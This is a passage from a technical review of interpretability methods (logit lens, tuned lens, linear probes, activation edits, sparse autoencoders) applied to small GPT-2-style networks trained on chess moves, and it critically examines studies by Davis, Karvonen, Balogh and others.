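The reading taken before layer 1 highlights c1, which can't be the answer because the bishop has to leave that square. This highlight only reflects the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end, so a vector that holds little besides the token c1 will usually give c1 a high score. The layer 1 reading still highlights c1. In the English-language GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the input token almost never showed up as a guess after the first layer.

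By layer 2 the model favours e3, which the bishop on c1 can reach only if the pawn on d2 has moved. A network that used only the latest token could also favour e3, because it is a common destination for a bishop from c1, so this preference doesn't show that two layers are enough to check the diagonal. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports similar frequency-based guesses in language models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English text made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of those frequent-token guesses.

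One could distinguish the two explanations by collecting games in which a bishop leaves c1 while another white piece stands on e3. If layer 2 still favours e3 in those games, it is relying on frequency. If it no longer favours e3, it is already using the position. Either result could come from pattern recognition, without the model representing a future move.

### Direct logit attribution

Davis and Sukthankar call their method direct logit attribution, but they cite nostalgebraist's post and describe the logit lens. As *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains, the logit lens reads everything accumulated in the residual stream up to some layer, while direct logit attribution reads the output of a single component, such as a head or a feed-forward layer.

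Attribution is possible because the final residual stream is a sum. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact decomposition for networks whose final normalisation only rescales. If $w$ is the direction that raises the score of one token relative to another, the first token's lead is

$$\frac{w \cdot h^{(0)}}{\rho} + \sum_{j} \frac{w \cdot a_j}{\rho} + \sum_{k} \frac{w \cdot f_k}{\rho},$$

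where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $a_j$ are the outputs of the heads, $f_k$ are the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and $\rho$ measures the size of the final residual stream. Every component has the same divisor, so the shares add up to the lead. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts a mean and adds $\beta$, which requires a little more bookkeeping.)

In this invented example, a four-layer network chooses between e3 and d2 for the bishop. For simplicity, the starting vector favours neither square and the normalisation changes nothing.

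| Layer | What the layer adds to e3's lead (attribution) | e3's lead after the layer (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

At layer 4 the lens shows a strong preference for e3, although that layer pushed towards d2. Parts of real networks also push in opposite directions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies how language models pick up labels from examples in a prompt. Attention contributed +0.66 to the shift between two labels in layers 30 to 35 and +0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late feed-forward layers contributed −0.11.

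Attribution also misses indirect effects, because it credits a score only to the component that wrote it. Suppose a head in layer 3 brings in the information that d2 is empty, and the feed-forward part of layer 9 uses it to raise the score of e3. Attribution credits the increase entirely to layer 9, although the model would have chosen a different move without layer 3's information. To measure a layer's contribution including its indirect effects, a researcher has to remove or replace its output and see what changes.

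### Three measures of agreement

Davis and Sukthankar compared each layer's reading with the final output in three ways. Cosine similarity treats the two lists of 77 scores as vectors $u$ and $v$ and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Precision at K (P@K) compares only the top of each ranking. In its usual form, it is the share of the early layer's top K tokens that are also in the final layer's top K. For K = 1, it is 1 if both layers rank the same token first and 0 otherwise.

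Davis and Sukthankar introduced magnitude precision at K (M-P@K) because ordinary precision treats all misses alike. It takes the early layer's top K tokens, adds up the probabilities that the final layer gives them, and divides by the largest total that any K tokens could have reached:

$$\text{M-P@}K = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{early top } K} p_{12}(t)}{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{final top } K} p_{12}(t)},$$

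where $p_{12}$ is the probability after layer 12.

Suppose the final layer gives four moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. An early layer that ranks the second move first has a precision at 1 of 0, but its magnitude precision at 1 is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If it ranks the third move next, its precision at 2 is 1/2 and its magnitude precision at 2 is 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. If it ranks the first move next, both measures at 2 are 1, even though the two moves are in reverse order.

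The score depends only on the order in which the early layer ranks the moves, not on how much probability it gives each one. A layer that spreads its probability almost evenly gets the same score as one that puts 99% on a single move, provided both rank the moves in the same order.

With K = 5, the measures can also reflect legality more than choice. In the example, only four moves have more than negligible probability. An early layer that has these four in its top five, in any order, gets a magnitude precision of 1. Ordinary precision could fall to 0.8 if the two layers being compared have different squares of negligible probability in fifth place.

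### Early candidates and a late favourite

Davis and Sukthankar ran these comparisons on the same 1,000 opening excerpts as the attention tables and averaged over the 20 token positions. The starting vector was almost perpendicular to the final output, but by layer 9 the median cosine similarity to that output had reached 92%, which they take to mean that much of the computation is complete.

Precision at 1 varied widely at every layer, but considerably less for larger K. Davis and Sukthankar conclude that the model often identifies several plausible moves early, while its final top-ranked move typically emerges in the last three layers. Magnitude precision changed little between K = 1 and K = 2, so even when an early layer's top-ranked move differed from the final one, the final layer usually gave that move a good share of the probability too.

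Yet Davis and Sukthankar also conclude that the first seven layers contribute most to move selection. They cite as evidence the high scores from layer 8 onwards, their own review of many lens readings, and the regular attention patterns concentrated in layers 1 to 7.

The two conclusions are compatible if "selection" covers both finding the candidates and choosing among them. Narrowing 77 tokens to four equally likely ones removes $\log_2(77/4) \approx 4.3$ bits of uncertainty, and picking one of the four removes another 2 bits. If the early layers did the narrowing and the late layers did the picking, the early layers would account for about two thirds of the reduction without determining the move. In chess, however, people usually use "selecting a move" to mean choosing among a few plausible ones.

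The measurements don't establish that the first seven layers contribute most, even in the broader sense. Each reading includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so the similarity at layer 9 includes whatever layers 8 and 9 added. An early layer could also do essential work that doesn't appear in any reading, such as recording which pieces have moved. Attention patterns can't replace a measurement of the effect on the output.

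Gupta and colleagues found a similar two-stage process in language models. On multiple-choice questions, the valid answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the later layers chose among them. To test this, the researchers took the internal vector from one layer while the model was labeling a text "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one.

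In three of the four models, the behaviour switched at the layer that the intermediate readings had predicted. In Llama3-8B the two layers did not match, partly because words that were not allowed answers, such as "neutral", stayed near the top.

The same experiment would suit the LCB model. It would use two games that both end with the source square c1, where the model moves the bishop to e3 in the first and to g5 in the second. A researcher would copy the vector at c1 from the first game into the second after a given layer. If the model now plays e3, the vector already contained the choice by that layer. If it still plays g5, later layers are making the choice with information from the second game's earlier tokens. Repeating this at every layer would show where the choice settles, without relying on a lens.

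### Agreement with the last layer

All three measures use the model's own last layer, layer 12, as the standard. Layer 12 would therefore score perfectly whatever it predicted, and an early layer that matched it would too, even if the move were a blunder. Davis and Sukthankar call the last layer's top-ranked move the "optimal move", but no chess engine judged the moves. Their results show that early layers favour moves to which the last layer gives a high probability. Those moves need not be strong, because the model imitates players of mixed strength.

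Measuring each layer's playing strength would require rating its favourite move with a chess engine or playing its moves out in games. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) adapts the logit lens to the Leela network and finds that playing strength rises through the layers, even though the preferences among moves often don't change steadily.

Cosine similarity has a further problem, because it can be high when two layers choose different moves. Take four squares with scores of (−2, −8, −8, −8) at one layer and (−8, −2, −8, −8) at another. Each layer gives its favourite a probability above 99%, and the favourites differ, yet

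$$\cos = \frac{16 + 16 + 64 + 64}{4 + 64 + 64 + 64} = \frac{160}{196} \approx 0.82.$$

Both layers give large negative scores to the two squares that neither ranks first, which raises their similarity. A bigger vocabulary strengthens this effect. If each layer scored one of 77 tokens at −2 and the other 76 at −8, two layers with different top tokens would have a similarity of about 0.99. Most of the 77 tokens are illegal at any given step, and some, such as the promotion symbols, never occur in these openings.

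The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, because adding the same number to every score changes the cosine but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the four-square example, adding 6.5 to every score gives (4.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 4.5, −1.5, −1.5), and the cosine falls from 0.82 to −0.33.

How much this inflates the 92% figure depends on the average of the LCB model's scores, which Davis and Sukthankar do not give. The near-zero similarity at the start shows that a high value isn't automatic. Still, the figure doesn't mean that 92% of the decision is complete. The top-scoring move can change even after similarity gets that high, and the precision results show that it does.

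A comparison of probabilities would avoid the difficulty. In the original post, nostalgebraist preferred the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a reading $q$ with the final distribution $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For the two layers in the four-square example, it is about 5.9, a very large disagreement. Adding a constant to the scores does not change it.

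### Two kinds of prediction, and only openings

Davis and Sukthankar averaged over all 20 token positions, which combines ten predictions of a source square with ten of a destination. These can differ in difficulty. At the start of a game, White can move from ten different squares, but a pawn on e2 can go only to e3 or e4. If layer 8's top prediction matched the model's final one for 90% of destinations and 30% of sources, the average would be 60%, which would not show the difference between them.

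In language models, the first token of an answer tends to settle in a later layer than the rest. Gupta and colleagues tracked the layer at which each token of a correct answer to a factual question reached the top of the ranking. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, this happened around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. The first token largely determines the answer, and the later tokens complete it.

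If chess moves follow the same pattern, the late changes that Davis and Sukthankar report may come mainly from source squares, where the model predicts which piece to move, and the early agreement mainly from destination squares. That would matter for any attempt to find look-ahead, since the model compares moves by different pieces when it predicts the source square. Splitting the existing results into odd and even token positions would show whether this is the case.

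Openings probably make the early layers look better than they would later in the game. A knight leaving g1 in the first few moves nearly always goes to f3, so a layer can predict this from the latest token without knowing much about the position. There are also fewer distinct cases than games, because the model's prediction depends only on the tokens so far, and every game that starts with e2 gives the same reading after that token. Thirty moves into a game, most positions are new, and the usual square may be blocked or moving there may lose a piece.

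### Translating the early layers

When the logit lens finds no sensible move in an early layer, the layer may not have computed one yet, or it may hold the move in a form that the final matrix doesn't convert into a score. For example, layer 3 might choose e3 and write this along a direction in the residual stream that has no direct effect on the final scores, and layer 10 might then convert it into a score for e3. The lens would show the choice emerging at layer 10, although the model made it at layer 3.

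Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to deal with this. It adds a learned translation before the ordinary lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for what later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's format into the final one. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the model's output and the lens's reading.

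For the LCB model, each translation would have $768^2 + 768$, or about 591,000, adjustable numbers. Belrose and colleagues keep the model's unembedding matrix partly because learning a new one for every layer would take more adjustable numbers when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. With the LCB model's 77 tokens, a new matrix would need only about 59,000, roughly a tenth as many as a translation.

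The logit lens fails badly on some networks. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21, while the tuned lens worked in much earlier layers. For the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top reading was often just the input token in more than half of the layers, as it is at the start of the c1 example. They report that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2. This is encouraging for the LCB model because it has the same architecture, but the LCB model's weights come from entirely different training.

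*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a language model continues "the best of times" with "worst", and the result depends heavily on the lens. Under the logit lens, the relevant steps appear only in layers 9 to 11, but under the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one in layer 5 reads as "opposite". If the LCB model works similarly, its final favourite may exist well before the last three layers, which may only be converting it into scores.

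The tuned lens can err in the other direction. Its training rewards any translation that predicts the final output, including one that relies on information the model has not yet used. For example, after g1 in an opening, the first layer's vector identifies the token g1, and a translation could learn that f3 usually follows. The lens would then show f3 at layer 1 even if the model only arrives at f3 much later.

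To check for such shortcuts, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's vectors. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. So the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses, but the model may not yet have turned that information into a prediction at that layer.

Recent studies differ on how much tuning adds. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens is highly informative in the last third of a network but often produces gibberish in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues found that the two lenses produce nearly opposite readings of those early layers, where the tuned lens ranks mostly frequent tokens at the top and the logit lens mostly rare ones. They suspected that training the tuned lens might favour frequent tokens, so they trained one in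 which "the" counted a thousand times less, but "the" still dominated the early readings.

In other settings, the choice of lens made little difference. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to test whether a language model has already settled on the correct answer at a given step of its reasoning. The tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no result in at least 99.2% of cases. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found no significant change after switching lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts.

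Even when the two lenses agree, both may be missing something. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into another prompt and has the model put its content into words. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. If chess models behave the same way, a move's presence in the logit lens is better evidence than its absence.

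*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, rates the tuned lens below the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps, because the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The study introduces a third method, the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the residual stream at each layer affects the final layer's vectors, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix for each layer replaces the tuned lens's learned translation, so the Jacobian lens reflects how the model uses the information rather than what happens to predict the output.

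The Jacobian lens counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one. In a chess model, it might therefore pick up squares that the model is likely to name in a future move, which the logit lens isn't designed to do. Finding such a square would not show that the choice of the current move depends on it. The method may also not work on a GPT-2-style network. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to replicate it on GPT-2.

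Even in the large Claude models, the Jacobian lens finds little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it. An early layer of the LCB model has much to compute besides the next square, including where the pieces stand. Scores for 77 possible next tokens could not show the whole board, even if the layer represented it perfectly.

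## How the middle layers represent the position on the board

Researchers test whether a layer represents the position of every piece by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's internal vectors. They can then change the vectors along the directions the probe uses and check whether the network's moves change to match. The main studies used other networks trained on written moves, so their results apply to the LCB model only by analogy.

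### Reading a square with a linear probe

A square has 13 possible states: it is empty, or it holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. A linear probe for square $s$ at layer $\ell$ multiplies the residual stream $h^{(\ell)}$ by a learned matrix with one column per state, and turns the 13 results into probabilities:

$$P_{s,\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(h^{(\ell)}\, W_{s,\ell}\big).$$

Reading the whole board takes 64 of these probes per layer. The rules of chess give the true position after any list of moves, so a researcher can train the probes on some games and test them on others, while the network stays fixed. Each column of $W_{s,\ell}$ is a direction in the residual stream. The further the vector points along the column for "black pawn on e5", the higher the probability the probe assigns to a black pawn there.

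A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The position is not a linear function of the moves, because a knight's arrival on f3 matters only if the knight has not moved or been captured since. If a linear probe is accurate, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to get the position from the moves. A more powerful classifier could do that computation itself from traces of the moves, so its accuracy would be only weak evidence that the network had done it.

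However, the contents of some squares are easy to guess, because most squares are empty late in the game and the black king rarely reaches White's side of the board. Researchers therefore also train probes on a network with the same design but random weights. This network still passes along some information about its input, such as the latest token and the length of the game, which a probe can combine with the usual arrangement of pieces. Only accuracy above what these probes achieve can come from what the trained network learned.

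Comparing against an untrained network matters even more for facts that correlate with how far the game has progressed. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that probes on an untrained chess network scored 0.89 for castling rights, which players tend to lose as the game goes on.

### Accuracy and depth in two chess networks

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer GPT on 16 million human games from Lichess. These networks receive the game one character at a time in ordinary chess notation, so their input includes the letter of the moving piece, which the LCB model's input omits. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 further games and tested them on another 10,000.

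| Network | Squares read correctly by the best probe |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% |

The random networks do best on empty squares, with an F1 score of about 0.82, compared with about 0.48 for bishops. The F1 score combines how many instances a probe finds with how often it is right. The trained networks score above 0.97 for every kind of piece.

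An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four positions, since $64 \times 0.004 \approx 0.26$, so at least 74% of positions must have no wrong squares. At 95% per square, the average position would have about three.

Accuracy over all squares can also hide poor tracking of the pieces. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks with the LCB model's architecture on different games and objectives. The network most similar to the LCB model learned ordinary next-token prediction from 500,000 Millionbase games. Probes on its last layer correctly identified the contents of 90% of all squares. When they counted only squares where there was a piece or the probe reported one, accuracy fell to 75%.

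Karvonen's 8-layer network represented the board most accurately at layer 6, while the 16-layer network reached comparable accuracy only by layer 12. Both layers are about three quarters of the way through their networks, so the deeper network apparently did not work out the position as early as it could have to leave more layers for choosing a move. The training objective does not reward completing the board early, as long as the information needed to predict the next token is available in time.

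### Removing a piece from the represented board

A network could carry the position in its vectors and still choose its moves by some other route. To test whether it uses the position, a researcher can add a probe direction $p$ to the residual stream,

$$h' = h + \alpha p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the edit. Adding the direction for a black pawn on e5 should place a pawn there, and subtracting it should remove one.

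Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found a piece that the network was about to move, and subtracted that piece's direction. The written game stayed the same. Karvonen then drew five moves from the network and checked them both on the real board and on a board without the piece. These are the results for the 16-layer network:

| | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
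| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit changes how the network treats the missing piece's square, rather than only making the network less likely to move that piece. Without the edit, only about 41% of moves are legal on the changed board, mostly because the network keeps moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% are legal on the changed board and 85.4% are legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of the moves are legal only with the piece gone. A queen might, for example, move to the square that the piece had occupied. If the edit had only made the piece less likely to move, nearly all the moves would still be legal on the original board.

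When Karvonen edited the model's activations to remove a pawn from c2, the other pawns also became less distinct in the probes' output. Adjusting the strength of the edit for each move raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, so part of the original shortfall came from edits that were too strong or too weak.

These edits give causal evidence that the network uses a representation of the current position. They do not help determine whether it chooses moves by pattern recognition or look-ahead, because both can start from the current position.

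### A larger training set and a stricter measure

The network that Davis and colleagues used in their 2026 study is closer to the LCB model. It is a 12-layer GPT-2 with vectors of 768 numbers, and its tokens are squares. They trained it from random weights on the 94 million rated bullet and blitz games (fast games of up to about five minutes per player) played on Lichess in June 2023. The players, who included some programs, had ratings from 700 to over 3000 Elo, the standard scale of chess strength.

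On games from 2013, the network recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time. Most of its errors came right after pawn promotions, whose tokens occur about once in a thousand. It predicted the exact next token 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the LCB model.

To grade edits, Davis and colleagues introduced legal move probability mass (LMPM). Let $y$ be the network's probabilities for the next token and $G_B$ the set of tokens that could form part of a legal move on board $B$. Then

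$$\text{LMPM}(y, B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v.$$

Suppose the network gives 0.70 to a pawn on e4, 0.25 to a pawn on d2 and 0.05 to an empty square. If both pawns can move, the LMPM is 0.95. If the e4 pawn is blocked, the same probabilities give an LMPM of 0.25. The measure uses all the probabilities instead of just the top choice, but it does not measure whether the moves are good or likely.

Davis and colleagues work through one edit after the moves "e2e4 d7d5". White's pawn on e4 can capture the pawn on d5, and the network gives this 75.8% of its probability. The edit changes the represented position into the one after "e2e4 e7e5" by moving two black pawns:

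$$u = W_{d7}[p] + W_{e5}[p] - W_{d5}[p] - W_{e7}[p],$$

where $W_{d7}[p]$ is the probe's column for a black pawn on d7. On the new board, a black pawn on e5 blocks the e4 pawn, which has nothing to capture and so cannot move. After the edit, the network gives the e4 pawn almost no probability and the pawn on d2 76%.

After "e2e4 e7e5", players most often move the knight from g1. The edited network outputs a legal move, but probably not the one it would output if it had received those moves as input. Comparing the two outputs would show how much information about the original game remains after the edit.

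For the main experiment, Davis and colleagues stopped each game at several points between tokens 5 and 35. They found the square that the network ranked first and subtracted the direction for the piece on it. They scaled every edit to half the length of the normalised residual vector:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.5\,\frac{\|\text{LN}(x)\|}{\|u\|}\,u.$$

Much weaker edits had little effect, and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. The results come from about 498,000 edits, except for the unedited model's score on the board without the piece, which comes from a second batch.

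| Vector added | Board used for grading | Mean LMPM |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 |
| None | Piece removed | 0.410 |
| Probe direction | Piece removed | 0.888 |
| Network's own vector from six tokens later | Original | 0.550 |
| Network's own vector from six tokens later | Six tokens later | 0.620 |

The probe edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 0.410 and the network's normal level. They changed the top choice 99.95% of the time, while random vectors of the same length changed it only 1.25% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

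The vectors from six tokens later are a weaker comparison. Davis and colleagues call this intervention a patch, but they added the later vector to the current one instead of replacing it, so the network received a blend of two positions. Six tokens normally make three moves, so the two positions usually had different sides to move. The poor scores may reflect this mixture.

In the January 2026 preprint of the study, Davis and colleagues also trained separate probes for colour and type of piece, and found that the direction for a black bishop is close to the sum of the directions for "black" and "bishop". The network seems to reuse the colour and type directions instead of learning 12 unrelated piece directions for every square. They also report that removing a piece worked on most squares, but worked badly for black queens on White's first rank, especially on a1. They suspect a link with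 promotion, because black pawns promote on that rank and the network handles promotions poorly.

### Why reading and editing peak at different depths

In this network, probes read the board more accurately up to the middle layers, after which their accuracy stays about the same. The table gives the percentage of squares they read correctly at each layer.

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
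|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

The "input" column covers vectors that contain only the latest token and its place in the game, so 78% is a baseline. Davis and colleagues found that accuracy peaks slightly at layers 7 and 8, where the F1 score is also highest. Their accuracy is well below Karvonen's 99%, possibly because they took their test positions from the last few tokens of each game. Balogh and Jelasity found that probes get worse at placing pieces as games go on.

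The effect of edits follows a different pattern across the layers. According to the preprint, changing the input vectors or layer 1 had very little effect. The effect became substantial at layer 3, stayed strongest through layer 7 and then declined. The mean of 0.888 therefore cannot include many edits made only to the first layers. It presumably comes from editing several layers together, or from the layers where edits work.

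Karvonen found a similar curve for edits to a single layer of the 8-layer network:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal with the piece removed (%, rounded) | 8 | 23 | 48 | 73 | 86 | 77 | 57 | 43 |

Editing works best at layer 5, just before layer 6, where the board can be read most accurately. (Karvonen's text calls the best editing layer 4, apparently counting from zero, but under either count it comes before the best layer for reading.) Edits to the last layer did about as well as no edit. Edits to the first two layers did worse than no edit, so they must have damaged the network's predictions.

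Davis and colleagues explain that an early edit fails because the network has not yet encoded the position, and a late edit fails because the layers that use the position have already run. Suppose layers 5 to 8 use the black pawn on e5 to lower the score of the pawn on e4. Removing the black pawn at layer 4 changes what those layers compute. By layer 10, the lower score is already in the residual stream, so removing the black pawn there does not undo it. Without the edit, a probe at layer 10 can still detect the black pawn, because information stays in the stream after its last use unless a later layer removes it.

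The failure of edits at early layers has other possible causes. Later layers still have access to the whole move history, so they might restore a removed pawn. The early probes are also less accurate, so the directions they give may be poor ones for editing. A researcher could separate these explanations by removing a pawn at layer 2 and checking whether it reappears when the board is read at layer 7, which would show that later layers had restored it.

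An Othello experiment supports the explanation for failure at late layers. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies a network that learned the game in more than one notation, and uses a rotation to convert its vectors from one notation to another. At layers 1 to 7 of 8, the conversion worked throughout the game. At layer 8, it worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on, because the network has already done its computation in the original notation by then and the rotation can only relabel the output.

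The best layer for editing can come before or after the best layer for reading. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied how emotions affect three models that process text, sound and images. In one 28-layer model, probes read emotion best at layer 27, but adding a "joy" direction there did no more than adding a random one. Adding it at four middle layers together had about 26 times the effect, while adding it at a single middle layer, a fairer comparison, had about seven times the effect. In another of the three models, the best layer for reading came before the best layer for editing.

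*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for speech models. In one test, probing worked best at layer 9 and editing at layer 23, while in another the best layers were one apart. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a network uses information, and the order found in the chess networks must be tested separately in the LCB model.

### Sparse autoencoders do not improve the edits

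A linear probe finds only what a researcher has trained it to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to discover a network's concepts without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that encodes a vector and then reconstructs it. In the basic sparse version, the encoding is a long list of features $f(x)$, most of them zero:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

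ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1,$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Ideally, a feature would correspond to a single concept, such as a white knight on f3.

Davis and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer, using a design refined to avoid shrinking the reconstruction. Each had 12,288 features, 16 times the length of the residual vector. They derived edit directions from the features both by training a linear probe on them and by subtracting the average features for positions without a given piece from the average for positions with it.

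With either kind of direction, the LMPM on the edited board was about 41%, almost the same as without any edit. The 41% "success rate" that the abstract reports for sparse autoencoders, compared with 88% for linear probes, therefore represents almost no success. The small improvements were statistically significant, but even tiny differences can be in a sample of about 404,000.

The features were also worse for predicting the board position. The best probe trained on them reached 88% accuracy, at layer 10. In the first five layers, probes trained on the features did no better than the 78% accuracy obtained from the input vectors.

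Davis and colleagues blame the lack of supervision, because an autoencoder can lower its error by combining unrelated facts into one feature, and nothing in its training favours the categories of chess. They consider information loss from sparsity a less likely cause. But on average only about 14 features were active at once, and most positions in the first 35 tokens contain more than 20 pieces. That is too few features to represent each piece separately, so the penalty on active features may have forced the autoencoders to combine pieces.

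Sparse autoencoders can capture more of the board than this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the best ones in a 2024 chess study had a board reconstruction score of 0.85. Linear probes again did better, scoring 0.98, while autoencoders trained on a random network scored 0.01.

### Different move orders that reach the same position

If a network fully converted the move history into a position, it might represent two games the same way when they reached the same arrangement of pieces through different moves. Davis and colleagues tested this by taking 200,000 move sequences and selecting the arrangements that at least ten different sequences had reached. For each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between vectors for the same arrangement and subtracted the average similarity between vectors in general.

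| Layer | Input | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above average | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The excess was statistically significant at every layer. At the last layer it was about 7.6 times the standard deviation of similarities between random pairs. Davis and colleagues conclude that the representation is path independent, meaning that it depends on the position and not on how the game reached it.

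That conclusion is too strong. Vectors whose similarity is well above chance can still differ, and even a small difference can matter if it lies along a direction that later layers use. The comparison also makes high similarity easier to reach, because an arrangement that ten or more sequences reach is probably an opening. Those sequences are likely to share most of their moves and have similar lengths, unlike random pairs. A better comparison would use games of equal length that share most of their moves but end in different positions.

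The rise in similarity after layer 8 probably has little to do with the board, since the probes decode the board slightly less accurately there. Players tend to choose similar moves in the same position, so the last layers have to produce similar predictions for it, which would make their vectors more alike. The vectors should not always be identical, because the same arrangement of pieces can come with different castling rights.

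A stricter test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that reach the same position. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an Othello network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 out of 1 on this test, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The chess networks also learned from human games, so this test would be a useful check on them.

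Davis and colleagues also infer that one edit should work at different times in a game if the position is the same. The edit may be able to keep the same direction, but its strength apparently has to change. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that edits should weaken exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid.

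### Accurate boards and illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity reach a more sceptical conclusion than Davis and colleagues. They find that in most of their 24 networks, the board position that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next token. For each network, they compared the direction that would most improve the probe's reading with the direction that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular in every case.

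Training a network to report the board position as well as predict moves also did little to increase its share of legal moves. For networks trained on 16 million Lichess games, that share stayed at about 99.8%, although the probe's accuracy rose from 97.0% to practically 100%.

Much of the disagreement comes from which layers the researchers studied. Balogh and Jelasity trained and read their probes only at the last layer, where Karvonen's edits did no better than no edit. If the middle layers have already used the position to score the moves, the model no longer needs what remains of it at the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity's result therefore shows little about layers 3 to 7, but it is a good reason not to take an accurate probe as proof that a network uses the information the probe reads.

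Their main experiment tests whether the networks have learned the rules. An opponent program plays whichever legal move makes the network give the most probability to an illegal reply. The standard Lichess network makes legal moves 99.85% of the time in ordinary games, but the program forced it into an error, such as an illegal move or declaring the game over too early, in about 39% of games. After 60 random legal moves, this rose to 86%. The network evidently knows the rules less reliably in positions unlike those people usually reach, and its representation of the board may be less reliable there too.

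The benchmark by Walker and Lyons measures how well networks can track the board when that is their only task. A position counts as correct only if every detail is right, including the move counters. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a running summary after every move instead of looking back over the earlier moves.

| Test games | Exactly correct positions, networks of about 18 million parameters | Exactly correct positions, about 40 million |
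|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.85–99.94% | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random legal games of the same lengths | 92.51–98.06% | 96.60–99.03% |

On longer random games, the best network got only about 80% of positions exactly right. As of 2026, even fairly small networks can track human games almost perfectly, but they still make errors on random games. These networks received the correct position as a training target at every step. For a network trained only to predict moves, tracking a piece that is unlikely to affect the next move does less to reduce the training loss.

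### From the move history to the board

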